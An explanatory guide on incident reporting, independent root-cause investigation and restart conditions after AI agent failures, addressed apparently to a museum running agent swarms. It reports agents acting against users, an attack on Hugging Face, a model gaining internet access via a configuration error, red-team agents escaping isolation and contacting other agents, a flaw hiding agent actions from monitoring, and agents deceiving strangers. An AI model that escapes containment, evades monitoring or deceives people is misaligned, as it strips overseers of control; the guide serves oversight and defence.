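- California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer count too.

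The last two duties fall on companies that develop models, so the first is the most likely to apply to a museum that rents the model its agents run on. None of the three would clearly apply if the agents had only left a few harmless posts on a chemistry wiki. Deadlines and definitions also change, and 72 hours is too little time to find a lawyer, so the museum should ask one before the release which authorities it would have to notify.

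### Finding the cause

An operator investigating itself has reasons to accept a convenient explanation. In late July 2026, METR called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

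METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the planned fix would remove it. For this, they need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

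METR's investigation at OpenAI a few weeks later fell well short of this, mainly because METR could not run the research model and had to leave out the company's response. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should require investigations above a certain severity and give investigators the kind of access that the US board for aircraft accidents has. METR has some stake in its proposal, because it would be an obvious candidate to do such work. The argument for the proposal is still strong, because outsiders can't check an explanation if only the operator has the records needed to test it.

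Giving investigators full access also creates some risk, because it means running the research model again after OpenAI locked it away to prevent another incident. Running it in a closed environment with simulated targets and no connection to outside systems would reduce that risk. A full investigation may also take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

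The museum's investigators can do the same on a smaller scale, using saved files and the comparisons that distinguish emergence from other possible causes. Until they can reproduce the failure, they don't know its cause, however convincing their explanation sounds.

### Deciding when to restart

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, first after the attack on Hugging Face in July and again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and warned that it might have to pause again.

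Before restarting training, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network, barred internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

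OpenAI sensibly tested the repairs with agents and published the results. But outsiders cannot check whether the company was "confident", and OpenAI decided for itself when it had met that condition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

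The exercise also tested mainly whether agents could escape when told to try. A company needs to know both this and whether they try when nobody tells them to. Better barriers reduce the harm from a model that looks for ways out, but they don't remove its tendency to look for them.

The museum can avoid a vague standard by writing its conditions for restarting before the release, when nobody is under pressure to resume:

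| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff know the cause | Investigators can make the failure happen in a closed world and prevent it by removing the cause |
| The repair works | At least 30 clean runs in a row since the last change, and more if the failure harmed outsiders |
| Little residue remains | Two independent searches suggest that hardly anything is missing |
| The agents' old access no longer works | Staff have tried the old passwords and keys |
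| Staff can stop every agent | A test on a full-sized swarm leaves none running, even after a network split |
| Outsiders know what happened | The museum has contacted everyone on its list and dealt with their replies |
| Somebody independent agrees | A person outside the project has checked the evidence and can refuse |

Even if the museum meets these conditions, it should restart with fewer agents and powers than before, at least one stage back in its original plan. If it can't find the cause, it should keep the agents in the closed world. Thirty clean runs might be enough after a problem with overlong entries, but not after agents have deceived strangers.
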